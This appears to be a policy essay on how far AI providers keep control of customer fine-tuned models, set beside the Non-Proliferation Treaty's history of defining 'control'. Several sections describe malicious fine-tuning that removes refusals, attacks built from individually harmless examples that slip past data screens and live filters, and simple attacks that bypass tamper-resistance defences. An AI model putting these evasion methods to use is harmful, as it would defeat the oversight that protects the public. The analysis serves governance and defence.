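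A high score on a benchmark of harmful questions is also weak evidence that a model would enable real harm. StrongREJECT rewards answers that are specific and convincing, so a recipe that doesn't work can still score well. The chemistry questions FAR.AI used have right answers, but picking one from a list is much easier than making a dangerous substance in a laboratory. People who want to cause harm may also lack materials, patience or practical skill, which a model can't simply supply. The cyber range is more realistic because the model has to carry out the whole attack, though against a simulated company.

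Better evidence would come from testing what a retrained model can help people do, because a test of the original model would measure its refusals and miss the abilities they hide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, calls for such tests of open-weight models, arguing that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning. The argument applies equally to any closed model that a company plans to let customers retrain.

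Such tests should also compare the retrained model with what a hostile customer could get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so Claude 3 Haiku with its refusals removed probably adds very little risk. GPT-6.2 Astra without refusals could add a lot, particularly for cyberattacks, if the provider's filters did not stop it.

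## What can the provider still prevent, detect or switch off?

A provider that runs a fine-tuned model on its own machines can refuse the customer, reject the training data, block the finished model, filter its answers and delete it at any time. But the provider can only act on misuse it notices, and detection is the weak part. When researchers used an AI agent to inspect fine-tuning jobs in 2025, it missed nearly half of the malicious ones.

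Microsoft documents its Azure service in enough detail to follow a job from one control to the next.

### Who may tune a model

Most Azure customers don't have to register to use a model. Microsoft requires a form only from customers who want to use a limited-access model or to modify the filters or abuse monitoring. Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 only if Microsoft invites them.

Requiring an invitation lets Microsoft find out who the customer is and what the model is for before the customer uploads any data. This is one of the few controls that don't depend on recognising harmful text. But Microsoft sets the criteria, so other governments would have to trust its judgement unless a treaty set minimum standards.

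Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also describes permissions within the customer's organisation that let ordinary users train a model but only someone with an owner's role deploy it. This protects a company from a careless employee, but it doesn't protect against a hostile customer, because the customer decides which staff get which role.

### Checks before the model goes into service

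Customers cannot change the thresholds Microsoft uses to screen training data. If a job fails, Microsoft asks the customer to fix the data and try again, and does not charge for the failed job.

Permission to relax other safeguards doesn't exempt a customer from the screening of training data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's forum, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that had approval to modify its live filters, but whose fine-tuning job failed because some of the training data contained violence. Ayala wrote that the organisation needed those examples for a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Some honest customers need harmful text, and a stricter screen would turn away more of them.

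Microsoft doesn't charge for the training if the fine-tuned model fails its safety test. If a customer pauses a job partway through, Microsoft also tests the partly trained model before the customer can use it.

These tests can go wrong too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model trained on data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. According to a reply, OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this.

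Microsoft keeps only the pass or fail result of the test, and customers can delete the training files they uploaded. An inspector who arrived a year later might have no way to tell whether the passes were deserved. A treaty that relied on these tests would need to require providers to keep the training data and the test transcripts.

### Filters, logs and withdrawal

Fine-tuning cannot alter Microsoft's live filter, but Microsoft can agree to switch it off. All customers can adjust how severe content must be before the filter blocks it. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for approval to turn it partly or fully off. Whether the filter stays on therefore depends on company policy, and a treaty could forbid providers from approving such requests for the most capable models.

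Monitoring covers the whole account. In the process Microsoft describes, programs first label harmful requests and answers and grade their severity. Other software then looks for patterns, such as a high volume of severe content or repeated attempts to jailbreak the model. If an account looks suspicious, a language model usually reviews a sample of its traffic, and Microsoft employees may step in when the confidence level of the automated review is too low. Microsoft emails the customer if it confirms abuse. Most customers then get a chance to explain or fix the problem, but they can lose access if the abuse is severe or repeated.

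Microsoft lets approved customers with highly confidential data turn off the storage and human review of their traffic, and acknowledges that this may make detection of misuse less accurate. It may apply stricter approval criteria for some advanced models. OpenAI can't monitor this traffic instead, because Microsoft doesn't share customers' requests, answers or training data with the developers of the models it hosts.

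The location of the logs could also cause trouble between governments. Microsoft stores the traffic it keeps for human review in the region where the customer set up the service, and employees in the European Economic Area review traffic from services set up there. The customer's government may therefore be able to obtain the records more easily than the provider's government, which would have to answer for the transfer under a non-transfer clause.

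Withdrawal is the simplest control, because the customer has no copy of the tuned model to fall back on. (Microsoft also deletes any deployment that nobody has used for 15 days, but this is only housekeeping. The tuned model stays in storage and the customer can deploy it again.)

Withdrawing access to the tuned model doesn't recover what the customer has already received, such as working code or written instructions. The longer the provider takes to notice a problem, the more of this material the customer can receive. The customer may also have used the tuned model's answers to train another model. OpenAI's guide recommends this technique, called distillation, for making a small model perform a specific task about as well as a large one.

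### An agent that audits the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a more thorough inspection between training and release. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from that year, access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and let it choose how to investigate.

The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole data set, question both models and compare their answers, and write and run code. It could also test the tuned model on a standard set of 330 harmful requests, or adapt the test to anything suspicious it found in the data. Adapting the test matters because some tuned models pass an ordinary safety test and misbehave only under conditions that the training data reveal. After about 20 steps, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

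The researchers used eight malicious models and five honest ones, all trained through OpenAI's service. They chose attacks that got past the existing checks, so the results don't measure how many cruder attacks those checks stop. The agent audited each model 20 times, making 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of honest ones.

With all its tools and the alarm threshold set at a score of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of its audits of malicious fine-tuning jobs and 1% of its audits of honest ones. It caught each attack in at least some audits. At the same false-alarm rate, the standard safety test alone caught 19.4% of the malicious cases, and reading training examples alone caught 23.1%. Of the methods in the experiment, the standard test is the most similar to the checks that Microsoft and OpenAI run on tuned models, which suggests that providers could detect many more attacks than they do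 now.

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of which are malicious. The agent would on average catch 5.6 of the malicious jobs (10 × 0.562) and miss 4.4. It would also flag about 100 of the benign jobs (9,990 × 0.01), so only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious.

The alarm is still useful because staff could examine about 106 flagged jobs by hand, but not 10,000. The provider could hold the flagged jobs during the review without rejecting them. The four or so malicious jobs that get through are a more serious problem, and making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps, as the second row of the table shows.

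| Auditor and false-alarm rate in the test | Malicious jobs caught, out of 10 | Malicious jobs missed | Honest jobs flagged, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all tools, 1% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 100 |
| One agent with all tools, 5% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 500 |
| Team of agents with two tools, 0% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0 |

The team in the last row consisted of ten agents that audited the job separately and an eleventh that read their reports, could investigate further and gave the final score. Although the team could only read training examples and question the two models, it flagged 49.4% of the audits of malicious jobs and none of the audits of benign jobs. A single agent with the same two tools caught only 5.6% when no false alarms were allowed. Auditing 10,000 jobs with the team would require 110,000 agent runs, compared with 10,000 for a single agent.

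The false-alarm rates are much less certain than they look because they come from only 100 audits. A 1% rate means one false alarm, and a true rate several times higher could easily produce the same result. Even zero false alarms would be unsurprising at a true rate of 2%, which would flag about 200 of every 10,000 honest customers. The audits also covered only five honest jobs, far fewer kinds of work than a real provider sees.

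Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One benign model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully. Because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, an auditor that searches thoroughly enough will find faults in honest customers' models. Newer AI models would probably be better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but they might also raise more alarms of this kind.

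Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but customers can tune GPT-5 on Azure only with reinforcement fine-tuning. An auditor of reinforcement fine-tuning would have to work out what the customer's grader rewards, and may not be able to read the grader's code if it runs on the customer's own server.

### The limit of checking one item at a time

The training-data screen and the live filters check individual training examples, requests and answers for harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a result showing that this approach has a built-in limit. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service using only training examples, and later requests and answers, that were each harmless on their own.

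The tuned model answered multiple-choice questions on harmful subjects, which is a long way from helping someone build a weapon. The attacks also got past a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had designed and that caught other fine-tuning attacks. The argument doesn't depend on how much harm this model could do, because even a checker that judges every item correctly will reject none of them if each is harmless on its own.

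The result also weakens account monitoring. Microsoft looks at patterns across an account, but those patterns depend heavily on how often the filters flag content and how severe it is, so the system has little to analyze when nothing is flagged.

Several controls don't depend on judging single items, so the result doesn't affect them. A provider can still check who its customers are, inspect a job as a whole, limit the amount of training and keep logs for a later investigation. It can also refuse to let anyone tune its strongest models and delete a tuned model without needing a reason.

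Auditing agents are among the controls the provider still has. The training examples in Egler and colleagues' eight attacks were also individually harmless, but an auditing agent still caught some instances of each attack by comparing the data with the model's behaviour. The eight did not include the institute's own attack, which was built to leave few traces and would probably be harder to catch.

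A provider could also repair every tuned model, so that it wouldn't have to work out which customers are malicious. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a second small adapter on 100 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Software compares the model's internal signals for each request with those produced by known harmful and harmless requests, and switches on the second adapter if the request looks harmful. Otherwise, the customer's version runs unchanged.

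On a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this cut unsafe answers from an average of 11.5% to 0.08%. Accuracy on the customer's task fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 92.3%. Unsafe answers stayed near zero even when harmful examples made up 90% of the training data.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from attacks that used openly harmful examples. The software also checks each request separately, so the institute's result may apply here too. The method works only if a provider runs the model, because anyone who held the weights could leave the second adapter off.

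### Safeguards built into the weights

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before the developer makes the model available, during fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning. Defences in the last two groups need someone to control the process. Once the provider loses custody of the weights, it can rely only on safeguards already built into them, so tamper resistance is the only kind of safeguard that could survive.

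These methods are meant to prepare the weights so that later harmful training fails. In one method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the developer simulates several steps of harmful training on the current model and measures how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals. The developer then adjusts the weights from before the simulated attack so that the model would still refuse after such an attack, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

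Another method, SEAM, tries to make the attack backfire. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. Call this direction *h* for harmful examples and *b* for benign ones. SEAM trains the model to lower

cos(h, b)

towards its minimum of −1, at which the two directions are exactly opposite. Someone who then trains the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks, and ends up with a compliant but much less useful model.

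Neither idea has held up well in 2026. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR, it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on two others. Two other methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama models' scores on a test of general ability from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the models' average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

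Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed the TAR and SEAM defences without fine-tuning. They used two well-known attacks that require few resources but that nobody had systematically tried on models with these defences. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. TAR generally resisted the attacks better than SEAM. The researchers also proposed extra training against these attacks, which made them less successful but did not stop them.

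Kuo and colleagues conclude that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it suppresses harmful behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. An attacker with the weights can try as many ways of reaching that knowledge as they like in private and needs only one to work, so the safeguard's designer has to block them all, including ways that nobody has thought of yet. TAR and SEAM concentrate on harmful retraining, so the researchers reached the knowledge by other means.

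An attacker can't recover knowledge a model never had, which is why the AI Security Institute's models trained on filtered data resisted attack for so much longer. But the evidence that removing knowledge works is weaker than the evidence that suppressing it fails. Hossain and colleagues didn't test methods that keep a model ignorant, and SEAM failed even though it includes an unlearning step. For now, the case for removal rests mainly on filtering data before training.

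### What survives a download

A customer who downloads an adapter for an open-weight model can attach it to a separate copy of the base model and run it on any suitable machine. The tuning service can still screen the data and test the model before the download, but afterwards it can no longer filter or monitor the use of that copy, or withdraw it.

A customer who downloads a model's full weights can also do the fine-tuning, so nobody else needs to see the training data or test the result.

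| Control | Provider runs the model | Customer downloads an adapter for an open-weight model | Customer downloads the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Yes | Before the download only | Only if the distributor makes them |
| Screening of training data | Yes | Only for training on the service | No |
| Test of the tuned model | Yes, and the provider can block release | Before the download only | No |
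| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | Only if the user installs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Logs and account monitoring | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Only of the service's own copy | No |
| Refusal training | Yes, but fine-tuning can remove it | Yes, but fine-tuning can remove it | Yes, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Yes | Yes, until someone teaches it | Yes, until someone teaches it |

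After release, the provider can improve only the controls it runs itself. If researchers discover a new attack, the provider can update its filters and retest every tuned model it stores, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

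## What has "control" meant under the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The United States has interpreted "control" of a nuclear weapon as the power to use it without a nuclear-armed state's agreement. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union argued for a much broader meaning that also covered owning, holding and handling the weapon. The two governments never agreed on a definition, which is why Article I has none.

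The treaty's negotiators argued mostly about West Germany. The United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads in Europe, many of them for its allies' aircraft and missiles. It was also promoting a multilateral force (MLF), a NATO nuclear force that several allies would own and crew together. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would obtain nuclear weapons through one of these arrangements.

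In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for an Irish resolution at the United Nations that asked nuclear states not to relinquish control of their weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a formerly secret official history, the two governments understood the resolution differently. American officials thought it allowed US weapons on allied soil and NATO's proposed Multilateral Force (MLF), while Soviet officials wanted a treaty that would prohibit the MLF.

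### The drafts of 1965

The US draft treaty of August 1965 prohibited nuclear states from transferring weapons "into the national control" of a state that had none, either directly or through an alliance. It also prohibited anything else that would increase the number of states or organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". This test depends on how many governments or organisations could decide on their own to use a weapon, not on where the weapon is or who carries it.

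Under this way of counting, the draft would have allowed Britain to merge its whole arsenal into a European force that decided by majority vote, because the number of independent nuclear powers would stay the same. Yet members with no weapons of their own would have gained a vote on using them. Britain's negotiator, Lord Chalfont, said publicly that he would prefer to close this option because Britain opposed any arrangement that removed an existing nuclear power's veto.

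The Soviet draft, which followed in September, prohibited giving non-nuclear states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". It also prohibited handing weapons, or control over their "emplacement or use", to an ally's troops, even troops under an alliance's command. A state could break these rules without being able to fire a weapon on its own.

Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the US National Security Council, thought the Soviet wording would prohibit NATO's existing arrangements. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, quotes his prediction that the Soviet government might drop that wording if the United States gave up the MLF. The two sides struck roughly this bargain a year later.

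### The concurrent-decision test

In January 1966 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed adding a definition of control to the American draft: "independent power to use nuclear weapons". George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, insisted on a more exact definition, the "right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision" of a state that already had them. The United States presented Ball's version at the disarmament talks in Geneva on 21 March.

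The American and British negotiators had objected to this wording. William Foster, the director of ACDA, complained that "concurrent decision" suggested two decisions, as if the ally and the nuclear power were equals. The British doubted that "fire" would cover dropping a bomb. They also pointed out that the draft defined "control" and "nuclear-weapon state" in terms of each other, and they suggested replacing "concurrent decision" with "consent".

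Officials in Washington rejected "consent" because a nuclear power could consent in advance, authorising an ally to fire whenever the ally saw fit, and still claim to have kept control. A concurrent decision had to be an explicit decision to release the weapons. Foster told the allies that "concurrent" meant "at the same time", so nobody could fire a weapon until a nuclear-weapon state had released it.

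Ball's definition referred to the "right or ability" to fire, so a government with either permission or the means would have control, even without the other. A nuclear power therefore had to withhold both.

American officials made a similar distinction when they discussed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told the Geneva conference in August 1966 that nuclear powers should eventually offer such explosions to other countries as a service. The device would stay in the custody and under the control of the state providing the service. An earlier American telegram had stated that the host country would have to agree to the detonation. The host could thus receive an explosion, or refuse one, without gaining control of the device.

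### The Soviet reply of 28 April 1966

Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator, attacked the definition in a speech printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Meeting* (1966). He said that "control" was a very broad word in English, and that American delegates to UN talks in 1946 and 1947 had used it to cover the production, ownership, handling and disposal of atomic weapons. The new definition left out possession, handling and disposal, except for the act of firing.

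He then said the American draft would let the United States give nuclear weapons to West Germany, which could keep them, transport them as it liked, mount them on its missiles and fly them on its aircraft. West Germany would need a nuclear power's consent only to use them.

Roshchin also argued that the veto showed the United States was proposing to allow proliferation with certain limits. If the treaty stopped nuclear powers from handing over weapons, he reasoned, non-nuclear states would have none to fire, and nobody would need a veto over their use. His predecessor, Semyon Tsarapkin, had said much the same in private, complaining that the definition forbade only the final phase of proliferation.

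This criticism of the draft was largely right. A state that has a bomb and an aircraft to carry it lacks only permission to use the bomb, and in a crisis it might not wait. The appeal to 1946 was weaker, because those talks concerned plans to put atomic energy as a whole under international control, so "control" naturally had a broader meaning.

Soviet officials were less demanding in private. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Oleg Grinevsky, a member of Roshchin's delegation, had told the Americans in March that the Soviet draft was not intended to cover NATO's existing arrangements. He said Soviet delegates would keep speaking against those arrangements but in the end would not insist that the treaty ban them.

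### "Physical access"

In June 1966 another Soviet delegate, Yuli Vorontsov, told the Americans that the real worry was West German "physical access" to nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, tried to base a treaty on this phrase. In his draft of 23 June, nuclear states promised not to help any other state achieve "physical access to nuclear weapons".

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supported the draft on the understanding that it would not change NATO's arrangements. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the government to agree on what "physical access" meant before showing the wording to anyone else.

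Fisher explained why this would be difficult. Allied troops were transporting American nuclear weapons and attaching them to their own planes and missiles. The United States kept formal custody, and the weapons had locks, but he doubted anyone could argue that these troops had no physical access. The government could define access narrowly, as the ability to detonate a weapon, take it apart or see how it was built. But Soviet negotiators would then want to discuss NATO's arrangements in detail, which Washington hoped to avoid.

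Foster made matters worse on 28 June, when he told the Geneva conference that the allies did not transport American nuclear weapons or attach them to aircraft. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told Rusk that this was untrue in *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1966). A military officer had cleared Foster's statement on the theory that a weapon was not a nuclear weapon until someone had keyed it to fire. Until then it was "merely a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Johnson thought this definition would be very hard to defend politically.

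The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, thought a ban on "physical access" would cover both too little and too much. It would allow the United States to let an ally order the firing of a weapon that never left American custody, which would clearly be proliferation. But most people would take it to forbid an allied soldier from carrying a locked weapon with an American guard beside him. Meeker thought the important question was whether the ally could use the weapon.

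Johnson proposed a ban on transferring "nuclear weapons or control over them". The ban on transferring weapons would cover physical access to the extent that it mattered. "Control" would cover cases without physical access, such as "a finger on the button" or a seat on a command council that no nuclear power could veto. The final Article I uses almost the same wording.

### How the definition disappeared

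The United States gave up its definition of control to get an agreement. In late July 1966, Fisher showed Roshchin a short text banning the transfer of nuclear weapons, as a personal suggestion, and said he would drop the definition. Vorontsov had already said that the two sides might only be able to agree on general language that each side understood slightly differently.

In New York that September, the negotiators added a ban on transferring control. They still disagreed about what "control" and "access" meant, but Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted the treaty to state only what it prohibited. This suited both governments because the United States could keep NATO's arrangements without asking for Soviet approval, and the Soviet Union didn't have to give it.

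Meeker had also seen drawbacks in defining control. The American definition tried to allow for the possible release of weapons to allies in wartime, which Soviet negotiators had attacked as a huge loophole. Meeker thought it might be better to leave this exception unwritten. He also saw no need to say that allies could keep a veto over the use of weapons from their territory, since the treaty's purpose did not require limiting that veto.

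In November the Soviet delegation offered two versions of Article I. One banned the transfer of control, and the other said that a nuclear state must not "relinquish" its control. The United States was about to accept "relinquish" when the Soviet government chose "transfer". Foster saw little difference between them. He thought "relinquish" might better protect West Germany's right to block the use of weapons on its soil, but that the United States could protect that right just as well by explaining its interpretation to the Soviets. The negotiators settled on "transfer" in December, although neither government had yet committed itself.

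Alberque lists what each side gave up. The Soviet negotiators dropped their proposed bans on "participation in" nuclear arrangements, on "access", on training and on "emplacement" on allied territory. The Americans accepted a treaty that ruled out anything like the MLF.

The wordings would have treated an ally of the United States quite differently, as the table shows.

| Wording | Ally carries a locked US weapon in peacetime | Ally can order the firing of a weapon in US custody | Ally can only block a launch from its territory |
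|---|---|---|---|
| "Independent power to use" (US, 1965) | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Part in "ownership, control or use" (Soviet, 1965) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Probably prohibited |
| Firing without a "concurrent decision" (US, March 1966) | Allowed | Prohibited, unless the US also decides to fire | Allowed |
| "Physical access" (Rusk, June 1966) | Prohibited, on an ordinary reading | Allowed | Probably allowed |
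| Transfer of weapons "or control over" them (final text) | Disputed | Prohibited | Allowed, in the US view |

In April 1967 Foster told the NATO allies how the United States would interpret the new text. A nuclear weapon was a bomb or warhead, but not the aircraft or missile that delivered it. Control was "the independent power to use nuclear weapons", the definition ACDA had proposed before Ball changed it. A transfer meant giving up custody of a weapon or any ownership interest in it. This partly met Roshchin's objection, because "transfer" now covered custody and ownership, even though "control" still referred only to use.

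A week later Foster gave Roshchin written answers to the allies' questions. According to these answers, the treaty did not deal with allied planning, delivery vehicles or the stationing of American weapons abroad. In May Foster added that the United States did not need a Soviet comment, but that official Soviet opposition at this late stage would cause very serious problems. Roshchin replied that he understood.

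On 27 May, however, Roshchin said that the Soviet Union rejected any "unilateral interpretation" of the treaty and would not be bound by one. He objected specifically to an answer about whether a future united Europe could inherit British or French weapons, and said he was not formally commenting on whether the American interpretations were correct. The Soviet Union had therefore not agreed with the United States on the meaning of "control", though it had stayed silent about NATO's existing arrangements.

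### Custody, locks and release in NATO

*The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States had about 100 nuclear bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey in 2024. In peacetime the bombs stay in American custody. In a war, the US president could release them for allied aircraft to drop. Allied crews train for this in peacetime without real warheads.

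Colangelo, drawing on the work of fellow legal scholar Mika Hayashi, describes the system as having two figurative keys, one held by the United States and the other by the host country. The host cannot use the bombs unless the United States decides to, but it can refuse to let anyone launch them from its territory.

The American key also took physical form in permissive action links (PALs), locks on the weapons that allied troops handled in the 1960s. A PAL keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. If the United States withholds the code, an ally can't use even a bomb already attached to its plane. The lock therefore takes away the "ability" to fire in Ball's definition, as well as the right. It also lets the United States exercise its veto by doing nothing, whereas a guard would have to stop someone.

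But a lock protects only against unauthorised firing. Fisher's narrow definition of access also included taking a weapon apart and seeing how it was built. A lock doesn't prevent someone from studying a bomb or removing its nuclear material, so the United States also needs guards and custody rules. Once the United States has released both the bomb and the code, the lock no longer gives it a veto.

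American officials gave two different explanations of why releasing a bomb to an ally in wartime would not break the treaty. In February 1966 they told West Germany that the release would be a "concurrent decision" by the United States, so the ally would not gain national control. In the written answers of April 1967 they said that no transfer took place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply. With the later explanation, they came close to admitting that the ally might receive control, but only after the ban no longer applied.

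Alberque writes that Rusk and Gromyko agreed in September 1966 that the treaty would not govern nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". The treaty contains no such exception. Meeker had found a precedent in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions without mentioning war. The US Senate had received a legal memorandum stating that the ban did not cover wartime use. Meeker still advised the government to make its position clear in Geneva, so that nobody could later accuse it of negotiating "under false pretenses".

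### Is nuclear sharing legal?

Russia made roughly that accusation at the treaty's 2015 review conference, saying that NATO members were violating Articles I and II because military personnel from non-nuclear states trained to use nuclear weapons and took part in nuclear planning. Alberque found only one earlier Russian accusation of this kind at an NPT meeting, in 2014. China told the 2022 review conference that nuclear sharing runs counter to the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has called on nuclear-weapon states to refrain from it.

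Alberque wrote his defence of nuclear sharing while working at NATO, though in a personal capacity. He argues that Soviet negotiators knew about NATO's arrangements and deliberately helped to write a treaty that would not affect them. This is a strong answer to Russia's 2015 complaint about training and planning, because the Soviet Union had dropped the language on training and told Rusk that the treaty should not ban consultation among allies.

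He goes too far, however, in saying that the United States worked with the Soviet Union to remove all ambiguity from the text. Vorontsov had recommended ambiguity, and Roshchin later refused to accept American interpretations as binding. The record shows that the Soviet Union tolerated nuclear sharing, but not that the two governments agreed on a definition of control that would apply to every future arrangement.

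The history is also a weaker answer to other countries, which joined the treaty on the basis of its text and took no part in the private talks in New York. Alberque replies that NATO's arrangements were well known, because officials had discussed them at the United Nations and journalists had written about them. But a government could know that American bombs were in Germany without accepting the American view of what would happen to them in a war. In 1965 the non-aligned members of the Geneva conference had also sponsored the UN resolution that called for a treaty "void of any loop-holes".

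Colangelo applies the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty. The interpreter may also consult the negotiating history, and a word can have a special meaning if the parties intended it to. The American definition of "control" is narrower than the everyday sense, so it would have to qualify as a special meaning, but it can't show by itself what all the parties intended.

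Colangelo concludes that nuclear sharing is legal, but he finds weaknesses in the usual defence. He thinks the host country's veto looks like some degree of control. Defenders reply that any country can decide what happens on its own territory. Colangelo calls this reply "rather anemic" because states can sign away such rights by treaty. Meeker's 1966 argument is better. He took the treaty's purpose to be limiting the number of places where someone could decide to start a nuclear war, and a host country that has only a veto does not add to that number.

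Colangelo's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an allied pilot who flies the plane and drops the bomb seems to have final control over it. In peacetime the pilot has no usable weapon, so the problem arises only after the president has released one. Defenders then have to argue that the president's decision counts as continued American control, or that the treaty doesn't apply in war, and the treaty's text doesn't settle either point.

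Any legal defence of NATO's arrangements also applies to similar arrangements by other nuclear powers. Russia announced in June 2023 that it had delivered the first nuclear weapons to Belarus, and Colangelo concludes that this is legal for the same reasons. Under the American definition, a nuclear power can station weapons in an allied country and train the ally's crews to use them, as long as it keeps custody and the final decision. Other governments can't easily check whether it does, because the treaty's inspections cover nuclear material in peaceful use and don't establish who holds the codes for the weapons.

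## Does hosted fine-tuning give the customer effective control?

Hosted fine-tuning can give the customer control of its own tuned version of the model, but not of the whole model. In the sense of "control" that the United States used in 1966, the customer can control its version if that version answers harmful requests and the provider's filters miss them. That control lasts until the provider notices and acts. Under the broader Soviet meaning, even a well-run service gives the customer a little control, because the customer decides when its version goes into service and when to delete it.

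### Six powers over a model

Someone with complete control of a model can run, stop, copy and alter it, see how people use it, and exclude others from it. A developer that keeps the only copy in its own data centre has all six powers, and it shares some of them with customers when it sells fine-tuning.

| Power | Ordinary customer of a closed model | Fine-tuning customer of a closed model | Person who has downloaded the weights |
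|---|---|---|---|
| Run | While the account is open | While the account is open | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Stop | No | Its own version only | Their own copies only |
| Copy | No | Only inside the provider's cloud, where the provider allows it | Yes |
| Alter | No | Yes, subject to the provider's checks | Yes |
| See use | Its own requests | Its own requests | Use of their own copies |
| Exclude others | No | Other customers, from its own version | Others from their own copies, but not from the model |

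Compared with an ordinary customer, a fine-tuning customer mainly gains the power to alter the model, keep other customers from using the altered version, and delete that version. It still can't run the altered model without the provider's machines, and it might not get to choose which country they are in. If a customer picks Microsoft's "Global" deployment type, Microsoft may process its requests anywhere Microsoft runs the model.

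The provider can also shut down a tuned version without the customer's agreement. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have tuned. Existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 5 January, so someone who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last day will be able to use the result for about nine days.

The customer can exclude its competitors from its tuned model, but it cannot exclude Microsoft. Microsoft lets the customer add an encryption key but always applies its own keys as well, and the encryption covers the model only while it is out of service.

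*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades outside testers' access on a scale from black-box, with minimal information about the model, to white-box, with comprehensive information. A fine-tuning customer fits badly on a scale like this because it can change the model's weights without ever seeing them.

Providers don't see everything either. Microsoft's reviewers can read a customer's stored traffic only after the monitoring system has flagged it or linked it to a suspicious pattern. Other hosts keep more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's cloud logs requests and answers for 60 days for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. A company that hosts another developer's model can therefore have powers that the developer lacks.

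### Levels of access

Most earlier writing places access to AI models on a scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman put fine-tuning in the API level, together with plain querying. She considered that level attractive partly because providers could track research and users were unlikely to create a "modified version" of the model.

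Fine-tuning through an API creates a modified version of the model, but the customer can't download it. A single scale of control works well when someone gains the powers to alter and copy a model together, as they do by downloading the weights, but less well for a customer who can only alter it.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, came closer to separating the powers. They treated chat, an API for getting answers, an API for fine-tuning and downloadable weights as different "access styles". They wanted companies to judge each style separately for governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, and to commit in advance to when they would grant or revoke access. They also urged extra caution with access that a company can't take back, such as downloaded weights.

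Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them a copy. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may do what with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by changing the system or building their own.

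Shevlane, writing when OpenAI was planning to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3, thought fine-tuning could fit this scheme if customers made their changes at arm's length and the developer vetted each one. On his account, a customer whose change passes proper vetting gains only what the developer meant to give. If the vetting fails, the customer has used an approved service to remove one of the use controls.

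How much that matters depends on where the other controls are. Fine-tuning can remove refusals but not the provider's separate filters. Ansari treats controls in the software that operates the model, such as limits on which tools it may use, as an intermediate case. These survive unless the fine-tuner also runs that software.

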